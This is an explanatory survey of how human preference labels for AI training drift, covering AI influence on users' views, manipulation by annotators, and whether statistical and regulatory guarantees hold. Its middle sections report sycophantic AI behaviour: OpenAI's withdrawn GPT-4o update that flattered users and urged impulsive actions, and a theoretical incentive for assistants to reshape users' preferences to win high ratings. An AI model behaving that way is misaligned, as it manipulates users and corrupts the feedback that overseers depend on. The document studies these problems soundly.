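That description may overstate the result, because they also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die out. With the default rates, the equations imply that when the simulation stopped, the strongly influenced population would still have 37% of the distance to the new norms left to cover, compared with 6% for the weakly influenced one. The strongly influenced population would reach 6% after about 350 steps. The simulation therefore shows a long delay, which could still do great harm if people had to adapt quickly.

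Tomašev and colleagues propose speeding up recovery by reducing the assistant's influence when the user falls behind the environment, while also increasing the assistant's learning rate. In their simulation, reducing the influence alone was not enough, because the assistant kept its old picture and later pulled the user back. But the method requires knowing how far the user is from the right values. A real developer does not know this and, as Tomašev and colleagues accept, would have to rely on indirect signals.

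They acknowledge several other limits. The updates are linear, so nobody in the model rejects a view because the assistant holds it. Every user has an assistant with the same settings. The population is made up of the same people throughout, so younger generations never replace older ones.

The most important assumption is that norms move in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in the assistant's influence makes the steady-state outcome worse, but only because they define a good outcome as closeness to the current environment. If a society were abandoning protections for human rights, the delay caused by the assistant would give people longer to resist. They agree that anchoring people to their past values could protect them against some harmful changes, and that their model does not distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones.

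### How much AI changes people's views

Experiments provide evidence that AI changes what people think, although the parameters in these models are not measurements. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. They also cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. In a third study, by Costello and colleagues in 2024, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would probably welcome that change, which is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

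A model's influence on people is a particular problem for preference labels if it leads them to rate the model more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model, which tended to endorse whatever the user had done.

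People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other model, and they were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and trusted the model more. A developer that trained on these ratings would make the model more sycophantic.

The experiment compared two AI models, so it does not show how far either one moved people from what they would have thought without AI. It also measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not what they later did.

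In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

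Sharma and colleagues could usually measure only the potential for harm, because they did not see what users did next. Some users may sincerely want to hand over their decisions, but others sent messages the AI had drafted and came back to say they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up from such a user would record approval at the time but not the later regret.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe signs appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, or different users may have started giving feedback.

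None of these studies examined whether people label a model's outputs differently after the model has influenced them. The Chatbot Arena voters who became harder to satisfy may be an example, since better chatbots could have raised their expectations. But the voting data do not include which other models people had been using, so they are not enough to establish the cause.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

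In April 2025, OpenAI saw how user ratings could affect the behaviour of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI thought other changes, including changes to the model's memory and the recency of its data, may also have contributed.

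Before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those positive signals and later called this "the wrong call". The trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people in the moment. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and said that it would add one.

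This episode shows how ratings can change a model, but it does not show that the model then changed the ratings. The full update was available for only a few days, and OpenAI published no measurements of its effect on users' opinions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with harms that users notice later, such as bad advice. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that maximises people's satisfaction over a long enough period will have an incentive to change their preferences. In their example, an assistant could learn that soothing Alice's worries about her health pleases her more in the long run than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied, and her long-term ratings would be high.

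### Limits on how far an AI may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI developers cannot avoid influencing people's preferences and should govern that influence instead. They start from the claims that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants to lasting values, that these layers change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction with others and with technology.

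Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule that a system must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences, because it would often recommend doing nothing. In their proposal, a system tries to improve the user's well-being within limits, which they call meta-preferences:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not set a person's short-term wants against their long-term commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
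- **Bounded influence:** the system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Some of these limits would be weak on their own. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's preferences after the change, so it would permit the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he would then approve. Epistemic integrity could prevent this if someone can reliably measure his factual errors. It would not help if the AI changed his moral views without misleading him about the facts.

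Bounded influence resembles the variation budget used for drifting preferences, but that budget is an assumption about how much people will change. Here the budget B is a limit that the developer must respect:

```
sum over all steps of the distance between
    expected preferences with the AI and
    expected preferences under a baseline
  ≤ B
```

The formula adds up the distance at every step, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget. With the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant keeps the user 0.04 units further behind the environment than they would be without its influence. Even after this difference stops growing, it uses up a budget of 2 every 50 steps. A much larger change that soon faded might fit within the budget.

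A second rule caps how far preferences can be from the baseline at each step. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, it would allow a sudden shift as readily as a gradual one if both ended at the same distance.

Kanwal and Tran leave the main choices open, including how to measure preferences, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences are part of the problem, as with addiction. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether a developer could enforce these limits on a real chatbot.

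Even a developer that wants a no-intervention baseline might struggle to find one. It could compare its users with people who do not use its model, but those people may use a competitor's chatbot or read text that AI helped to write. If AI has already changed their preferences in the same direction, the comparison will understate the model's influence.

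## Telling a change of norms from manipulation

When labels change, a developer can follow the change, correct for it or resist it. The right choice depends on the cause, which may not be clear from the labels, because many honest people who have changed their minds can produce the same totals as a few dishonest ones.

### One rise with three explanations

Suppose a developer shows annotators the same two replies in 2024 and 2026, and the share who choose reply B over reply A rises from 30% to 45%. Any one row of the table could by itself explain the whole rise.

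| Cause | 2024 | 2026 | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed minds | Each annotator rejects A 30% of the time | Each annotator rejects A 45% of the time | Follow the change |
| A changed pool | 20% of annotators belong to a group that rejects A 70% of the time, and the others reject it 20% of the time | The group makes up 50% of annotators | Reweight the groups |
| False labels | Honest annotators reject A 30% of the time | They still do, but about 21% of labels come from people who always reject A | Resist the change |

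A developer that follows false labels gives the manipulators what they wanted, while one that resists a real change keeps training on a norm that people have abandoned. Methods that track drift do not distinguish real changes from manipulation. Son and colleagues count a change in the annotators' demographics as one source of preference drift, so their method would adapt to a new mix of annotators as if people had changed their minds.

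Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous labels that force a choice between two replies. Such labels reveal the average preference, but not how much of the disagreement would persist if the same people answered again, or how many annotators had no preference and picked a reply only because they had to. An even split could come from two firmly opposed halves, from people who waver, or from people who see no difference. If two explanations predict the same labels, any test based on those labels will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

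Asking the same person twice provides some of the missing information. Saravanan and colleagues show that

```
chance that two different annotators disagree
  − chance that one annotator gives two different answers
  = persistent disagreement / 2
```

In the example, two different annotators disagree 49.5% of the time in 2026, whatever caused the change. One annotator who answers the same question twice gives different answers 49.5% of the time if everyone's mind changed equally, 37% if the pool changed, and 33% if some labels are false. But the rate would also be 33% if 21% of annotators had sincerely come to reject A every time, so repeated labels can show that a disagreement is persistent but not that it is honest.

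The guarantees also require a lot of data. According to the paper's formulas, about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 labels with a "no preference" option are enough to classify the disagreement about a single comparison with 95% confidence when the true values are 0.1 away from the dividing lines. Numbers this large are not strictly necessary, and the paper's simulations use far fewer. Still, a developer would probably have to pool many similar comparisons.

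### Remedies that work against each other

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists changes in the electorate and strategic coalitions as separate unsolved problems. A developer may face both at once, and the remedy for one can make the other worse.

Suppose the people who always reject A appear only in the last five of 100 equal steps, where they supply 21% of the labels. They raise the overall rejection rate from 30% to 30.8% if all labels count equally, and to 33.4% with a discount of 0.95 per step, which gives those five steps about 23% of the weight. An honest change of the same size in the same steps would have the same effect, because the discount depends only on a label's date. Anyone who knows when training will start can gain influence by waiting until just before then to submit labels. These results follow from the weights alone, and nobody appears to have tested them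 on a real system.

Rules that discard unusual annotators can instead hide a real change of norms. Suppose that 8% of annotators adopt a new norm and start rejecting 60% of a certain kind of reply, while the others still reject 30%. The true average rejection rate is now 32.4%. A developer that drops the 10% of annotators furthest from the average will remove all the early adopters and still measure 30%. A median can respond even more slowly, since it may not move until half the annotators adopt the new norm.

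*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for filtering out spammers on two datasets whose original researchers had recorded which annotators they considered spammers. In one dataset, the same 350 items were rated for safety by 123 people, 19 of whom had been marked as spammers. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and removing more than about 5% of annotators pushed the average label away from that of the genuine annotators.

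In Fleisig and colleagues' study of careless annotators, most spammers' labels looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters mostly targeted random answers. Someone who wants to steer a model has more reason than a careless annotator to blend in. As *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out, removing annotators who diverge from the majority raises measured agreement, so the usual quality scores give little warning of the damage this does.

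A check for odd answers makes manipulation harder. If manipulators would be caught for always rejecting A, they could reject it 70% of the time instead, but they would then need to supply 37.5% of the labels to produce the same rise. Their answers would also look exactly like those of the sincere group in the example.

Manipulators can fake a change or hide a real one. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), which studies classifiers that learn from a continuous stream of data, describes both attacks. False data can imitate a new pattern. It can also contradict a real change as it happens, which makes the classifier adapt too slowly.

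### Giving more weight to people who turn out to be right

Hao and Duan combine protection against misreporting with learning over time. In each round, annotators state how likely it is that one of two replies is correct, such as a reply saying that a road is congested. The platform averages their reports using each annotator's current weight and trains the model on the result. When it later learns the truth, it updates the weights:

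```
new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)
```

The step size α controls how quickly weights fall. Every weight shrinks, but accurate annotators' weights shrink more slowly, so their share of the influence grows.

An annotator who wants to keep as much weight as possible should report honestly. Someone who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60%, 0.28 if they report 80% and 0.40 if they report 100%. Some rules that reward accuracy can encourage exaggeration. If reports within 0.2 of the outcome earned a weight of 1, other reports within 0.5 earned 0.5 and the rest earned nothing, the same person would expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80%.

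Regret here is the total squared error of the weighted average, minus that of the annotator who was most accurate over the whole period. With N annotators and T rounds,

```
regret ≤ 3 × √( T × log(N) / 2 )
```

For 50 annotators, this limit on the total loss is about 94 after 500 rounds and 940 after 50,000. It grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the limit on the average loss per round falls from 0.19 to 0.02.

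Hao and Duan prove that regret under a median rule can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even if everyone is honest. Suppose one of three annotators always knows whether the road is congested and the other two always report 50%. The median is then always 50%, which adds 0.25 to the regret each round, because the rule never gives the informed annotator more weight.

Their method can also recognise a newcomer who is more accurate than an established annotator, but only slowly. With 50 annotators and 500 planned rounds, α is 0.083. If the established annotator starts with ten times the newcomer's weight and has an expected squared error 0.2 higher, the newcomer's weight becomes the larger of the two within about 140 rounds. With weekly rounds, this would take up to two years and eight months.

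All this depends on learning the truth. A traffic platform can check reports against California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, which send it data after a delay. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. A developer could treat the later majority opinion as the truth about which reply is more respectful, but annotators would then do best to predict the majority instead of giving their own view. A group large enough to sway the majority could also make its false reports look accurate. The proof allows for some errors in checking, but only if they don't depend on what annotators report.

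The proof also assumes that annotators want weight, or pay that depends on it. Someone who wants to steer the model could build up weight with honest answers and then lie about the one topic they care about. With the same α and 20 questions per round, one completely wrong answer lowers the annotator's weight by at most 0.4%.

### Three tests on the same example

Even when no correct answer emerges later to check labels against, a developer can collect labels in ways that make the three explanations predict different results. The table shows the share of annotators who would reject A in 2026 under each test.

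| Test | Changed minds | Changed pool | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the 2024 annotators again | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Ask new annotators, but give each group its 2024 weight | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Ask annotators whose labels will not train the model | 45% | 45% | 30% |

These predictions assume that the manipulators are newcomers, claim to belong to the two groups in the same proportions as everyone else, and lie only when their labels count. The developer needs about 160 people on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 45%, and about 3,800 on each side to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 33%.

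### Anchor items and overlapping panels

The first two tests rely on anchor items. Since the items stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the annotators or the conditions in which they work. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used this design with 63 researchers, who rated the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without knowing that it would return. The study reports that judgments drifted, but it lists several possible reasons, including familiarity with the idea and exposure to new literature, so an anchor item can show that a judgment has changed without showing why.

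People repeat their answers more consistently when they have a clear preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A developer should therefore include some anchor items on which most people have strong preferences.

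*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two responses were, and repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. This makes it harder to appear consistent by always favouring the same side of the screen. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which received the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. Such pairs catch people who are not reading, but they will not catch a manipulator who reads carefully.

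Asking everyone to label everything would be expensive, so a developer can use overlapping panels, in which some annotators stay from one batch to the next. Suppose Ana rejects 30% of the outputs in the first batch and 40% in the second, while Ben rejects 50% in the second and 55% in the third. The second batch suggests that Ben is 10 points stricter than Ana, so his 55% in the third batch corresponds to 45% for her. The rejection rate therefore rose by 10 points and then by 5, or 15 in total, although nobody labelled both the first batch and the third.

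*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) gives three conditions for this reasoning to work: a chain of shared batches must connect the annotators, the developer must assign outputs without regard to their difficulty, and each annotator's strictness must stay constant. If Ana and Ben both become stricter, their labels look the same as they would if the outputs had become worse. Anchor items can distinguish the two cases because their outputs have not changed.

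Panels cost more when annotators drop out. If half leave, the developer has to recruit 320 to have 160 left. Those who stay may also differ from those who leave. For example, if quality checks with an outdated answer key have removed the people who adopted a new norm, the remaining panel's labels will not show the change.

Annotators who recognise an anchor item can repeat their old answer to look reliable, or answer it honestly and lie elsewhere. Professional exams face a similar problem. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), exposing test questions changes what the scores mean, so secure testing programmes publish their methods and evidence but keep the live questions secret. A developer could likewise publish its methods and evidence, keep its anchor items secret, and replace a third of them each year so that consecutive years still share most items.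 New items cost money, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the comparison.

### Records of who answered and when

A persistent record links each person's labels over time under a pseudonym. With it, a developer can see whether a rise comes from returning or new annotators, and whether the rise is spread across many people or concentrated in a few accounts. If the record also includes relevant group membership, the developer can reweight the groups.

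Developers cannot cleanly sort annotators into good and bad from their records. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent each annotator in PluriHarms was and found a continuous range with no separate cluster of unreliable people, so any cutoff is the developer's choice.

Group information can protect some dissenters from being judged unreliable. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct label for each group and how often each annotator ignores it. In a simulation with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item, its estimates of annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct label for everyone. NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority annotators.

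This method could misclassify both honest and dishonest annotators. Early adopters of a new norm may be scattered across all the recorded groups, in which case their labels would look like errors. Manipulators could all claim to belong to the same small group, and their coordinated answers could then pass for that group's real opinion. Ivey and colleagues did not test either case. Detailed records also expose annotators' political or religious views to an employer that can fire them, which may make the annotators less honest.

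Timestamps can show that a rise began on the day the instructions changed, a new vendor started or a hundred accounts appeared. The speed of the change also helps. Even at the average pace at which US opinion on same-sex marriage changed, a move of 15 points would take more than nine years. A 15-point rise within a six-week contract probably has a cause other than a change of norms, unless a major event changed people's minds. Manipulators can respond by adding false labels slowly enough to resemble ordinary drift.

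Response times may also help, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of an anonymous group of people with different preferences. Choices alone cannot do this. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, but cautious people may need more. Someone who knows that fast answers count as strong preferences can also click faster to make their preference look stronger.

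### Changing what annotators expect to gain

The third test changes the motive for misreporting but keeps the replies the same. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind with a music player in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half of the participants, chosen at random, expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the rest were told that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second of two listening sessions, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time.

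The songs were random in every condition, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations. People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as often as those who had heard that listening time mattered. Expecting recommendations also changed almost every kind of behaviour that Cen and colleagues measured. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behaviour to influence the algorithms they used in everyday life.

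Most of this behavior was probably not dishonest. Someone who presses "like" more often because it counts may be giving the algorithm better information. The participants were choosing music for themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who want to change what a chatbot tells others.

A developer could adapt the design by telling a random half of its annotators that their labels will train the model and the other half that they will not. If the first half rejects A 45% of the time and the second half 30%, the difference shows that annotators answer differently depending on how they expect their labels to be used. It does not identify which annotators are responsible, and it may not come from manipulation, because annotators who know that their labels matter may read more carefully. Anchor items with clear factual answers would help to check this, since more careful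 reading should improve accuracy on those too.

The developer also has to keep its promise to leave half of these labels out of training, or annotators will learn to ignore such assurances. Manipulators who already distrust the developer may lie in both halves, and the test would then find no difference.

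## Governance guarantees that rest on preference labels

A developer that can explain why its labels changed still has to decide what to tell a regulator. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines could make three quite different claims:

| Claim | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | People disagree with at most 10% of the chatbot's answers | The labels come from the same distribution as the judgments people would make now |
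| Representative | The chatbot reflects the views of US adults | The annotators stand for that public, and training carried their views into the chatbot |
| Procedural | The training data were fit for their purpose | The purpose is clear, and the data still suit it |

One claim can be true while the others are false. A company could keep excellent records of its data and still produce a chatbot that most people disagree with.

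### A limit on disagreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a statistical guarantee for AI judges. Its method accepts a judge's choice between two replies only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge or gets no verdict. The method sets the threshold by comparing the judge's choices with a small set of human labels. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it until the upper confidence limit on disagreement reaches the permitted rate.

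A test on summaries used 500 human-labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement. The method was guaranteed to meet the target in at least 90% of trials and did so in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, giving a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement alone, with no margin for chance, met the target in only 47.5% of trials.

Each trial split one dataset at random, using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, so both parts came from the same distribution. A developer cannot ensure this when the labels are from 2024 and the users are from 2026. "Agreement" also means agreement with the majority. If 60% of people prefer the majority's choice in every pair, a judge that matches the majority 90% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time.

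Other methods limit a model's behavior more directly. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) limits a system's average score on a guardrail measure, such as its rate of safety violations. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the share of false claims in a model's answers about images. Both assume that the data used to set the limit resemble the cases the model will face later.

*IntroConformal* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

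```
true rate ≤ observed rate + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

where n is the number of independent labels. Suppose annotators disagree with 5% of the chatbot's answers in a sample of 1,000. For 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the limit is 8.9%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no labels, like the one Jung and colleagues use, would lower it to about 6.3%, but Hoeffding's formula is easier to follow.

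The limit applies to the distribution that produced the labels. To use it at a later date, the developer has to assume a maximum for how far that distribution has moved. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distribution has moved by at most 10 percentage points in total variation, the probability that a person disagrees with the chatbot has risen by at most 10 points, so the limit becomes 18.9%.

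This table assumes that the observed rate stays at 5% as the developer adds more old labels.

| Old labels | Limit if nothing changed | Limit after a possible 10-point change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 18.9% |
| 10,000 | 6.2% | 16.2% |
| 100,000 | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 15.0% |

More old labels reduce the margin for chance, but they cannot remove the added 10 points, because they only estimate the old distribution more exactly. The allowance needs to be this large because the rate would rise by the full 10 points if people came to judge one in ten answers unacceptable instead of acceptable and nothing else changed.

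### Using recent labels

A developer can reduce the allowance for drift by relying on newer labels, at the cost of having fewer of them. Suppose it collects 100 labels a month, the newest batch is a month old, and the distribution moves by at most 1 point a month. These are the margins it would have to add to the observed rate, in percentage points:

| Months of labels used | Margin for chance | Margin for drift | Total |
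|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 10.5 | 13.2 |

Five months is about the best choice here. Twenty months of labels are no better than one.

The same trade-off appears in conformal prediction, a family of methods that give each prediction a range, with a guarantee that the range will contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) tested the standard method on records of Australian electricity use. Over a long stretch, its ranges contained the true answer far less than 90% of the time, while a version that gave recent data more weight stayed close to 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that such weighting reduces the effective number of observations, so the results vary more.

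Barber and colleagues prove that the loss of coverage is at most

```
sum of (weight × distance) / (1 + sum of weights)
```

The distance for each old observation measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when that observation is swapped with the new one. For independent data, this can be almost twice the total variation distance between the distributions of the two observations. If that total variation distance is 10 percentage points for every old observation, the formula allows a loss of up to 19 points, so a 90% guarantee could fall to 71%.

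If all the old data came from a single distribution, a simpler argument limits the loss to 10 points. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses this argument, but adds that estimating total variation is impractical without knowing the two distributions. Unlabelled prompts can show that users are asking different questions, but not that people now judge the same answers differently. The developer has to fix the weights before seeing the labels, because otherwise it could choose whichever window gave the most flattering result.

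### Why strategic annotators set no limit

Developers can use surveys to get a rough idea of how fast opinions change, but not to predict how many annotators will misreport their preferences, because annotators may decide whether to misreport after they learn what the labels are for.

If at most 10% of the labels are misreports, the rate of disagreement in people's honest answers differs from the recorded rate by at most 10 points. Adding this to the allowance for drift raises the limit from 18.9% to 28.9%. Without an assumption about the share of misreports, the only safe limit is 100%, because annotators who disagreed with every answer could still produce a recorded rate of 5% by pretending to agree with 95% of the answers.

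Past honesty is weak evidence because a guarantee can change the incentives. A vendor that expects another contract if the chatbot passes has a reason to deliver labels that agree with the chatbot. Coordination also reduces the effective number of annotators. If the 1,000 labels come from 50 groups of 20 people who copy one another, the limit is 22.3% before allowing for drift or misreporting.

Strategyproof rules would remove the incentive to lie, but the impossibility theorem from voting theory means they require giving up other desirable properties. A developer can more easily limit annotators' opportunity to lie, for example by drawing them at random from the population, taking one label from each and paying everyone the same. The assumption that at most 1% or 2% of labels are tactical would then be much more believable than it would be for volunteers who choose their own prompts.

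### Speaking for a stated public

Some projects try to make a model accountable to a particular group of people. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. In 2025, researchers led by Meta released Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries.

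Both projects say which public their participants are meant to represent, so outsiders can ask whether they do. For a share near 50%, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but a subgroup of 50 has a margin of about 14. Participants who match the public on age and gender may still be unrepresentative, because people who volunteer for an AI project may have different opinions from people of the same age and gender who don't.

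Nearly everyone might vote for the principle that a chatbot should be respectful, then disagree about which of two replies follows it. A vote on principles therefore supports only the claim that the public chose the principles. To claim that the chatbot's behaviour also reflects the public, the developer would need to have a new sample of the same public judge its replies.

Coyne points out that agreement between annotators, a usual quality check, is a poor test when their role is to represent a population, because the population may be divided. If the public is split 60 to 40 on a question, 90% agreement among annotators would be evidence that the sample was not representative.

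The wording of the question also matters. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. Answers to the first question are predictions of other people's opinions, so a developer should not present them as votes on what the system may do.

### Data fit for their purpose

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants, to manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, this includes how providers label the data and what they assume about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

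Suppose a company trains a hiring assistant on recruiters' judgments of which of two summaries of an applicant is fairer. Article 10 would require the company to say what the labels are supposed to measure. They might measure recruiters' opinions, the requirements of discrimination law or the public's idea of fairness. Recruiters are the right people to ask only in the first case. If the company had asked the wrong people, writing this down might help it notice before an auditor did.

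These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because official standards were late. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. Providers therefore have no official standard for deciding when preference data are "sufficiently representative".

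Article 10 covers some of the ways labels change. Providers must look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which arguably includes a model that influences its own annotators. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, but this list does not include time. An auditor could argue that outdated labels no longer suit their purpose, but the article sets no maximum age for them.

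The new Article 4a could also make changes in norms harder to track. It allows providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A provider that relied on this exception could not keep records of annotators' group membership indefinitely to see whether a group's judgments had changed.

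The other provision is a grace period. Under the amending regulation, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without new obligations as long as their design does not change significantly. A hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep using labels from 2022 for years, even if people's idea of fairness had changed.

Article 10 also applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people use it. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model may never see the preference labels behind that model. Even where the article applies, a provider's file can be complete even if the assumptions stated in it are false.

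### From unstable labels to unsupported guarantees

The argument against guarantees based on preference labels has four steps:

1. A guarantee says how a model compares with people's judgments now, but it rests on labels that people gave earlier.
2. The labels support it only if their distribution has stayed the same or has changed by no more than a known amount.
3. Labels can change with time, incentives and the model's influence, and old labels do not show by how much.
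4. The guarantee is therefore unsupported.

The conclusion goes too far, because evidence for a limit on change can come from sources other than the old labels, such as repeated surveys, fresh labels and the design of the project. The argument does show that a guarantee about the present needs such evidence, and that collecting more of the same labels won't provide it. Claims about the past don't need it, because if 5% of a sample disagreed with the chatbot's answers in March 2026, later changes can't make that false.

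The best reason to be less worried is that preferences tend to drift slowly. For a single yes-or-no question, total variation is the change in the share of people who say yes. Even US opinion on same-sex marriage took more than six years to move 10 points, and most everyday norms have moved less, so an allowance of 1 or 2 points a year seems reasonable for many general claims about quality.

However, a small overall change can hide a large one on a particular topic. Suppose 2% of prompts concern a disputed term, and people's verdicts on all those answers reverse. Disagreement on the topic jumps from 5% to 95%, but the overall rate rises only to 6.8%. A regulator concerned about that topic would need a separate limit for it. Even if norms change slowly, a new vendor, new instructions or a coordinated group can change labels overnight.

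Reporting a wider limit is honest, but it may not be useful. If a regulator will accept disagreement of up to 10%, a limit of 18.9% does not help the developer. The developer could instead report the largest shift for which its claim that disagreement is below 10% would still hold. With 1,000 labels and a limit of 8.9%, the claim holds for shifts of up to 1.1 points. This rises to 3.8 points with 10,000 labels and 5 points with unlimited labels. The regulator can then judge whether a larger shift is plausible without having to accept the developer's estimate of drift.

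**Monitoring** replaces a forecast with fresh measurements. A developer that collects 1,000 new labels every month can calculate a new limit each time. But if each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of a year's 12 limits is wrong could be as high as 46%. To be 95% confident in all 12, the developer has to widen the margins, which raises each limit from 8.9% to 10.2% when the observed rate is 5%.

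Monitoring also lets the developer promise that it will probably notice a problem within a month or so, but not that the problem will never occur. A test that detects no problem is weak evidence that all is well, particularly if it uses few labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes this point ("Non-rejection is not approval") about testing whether an AI judge's stated confidence remains accurate on a new task.

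Many developers would use AI judges to make monitoring affordable and correct the judges' errors with a set of human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that reusing the same set for several models can seriously distort the results, especially comparisons between models.

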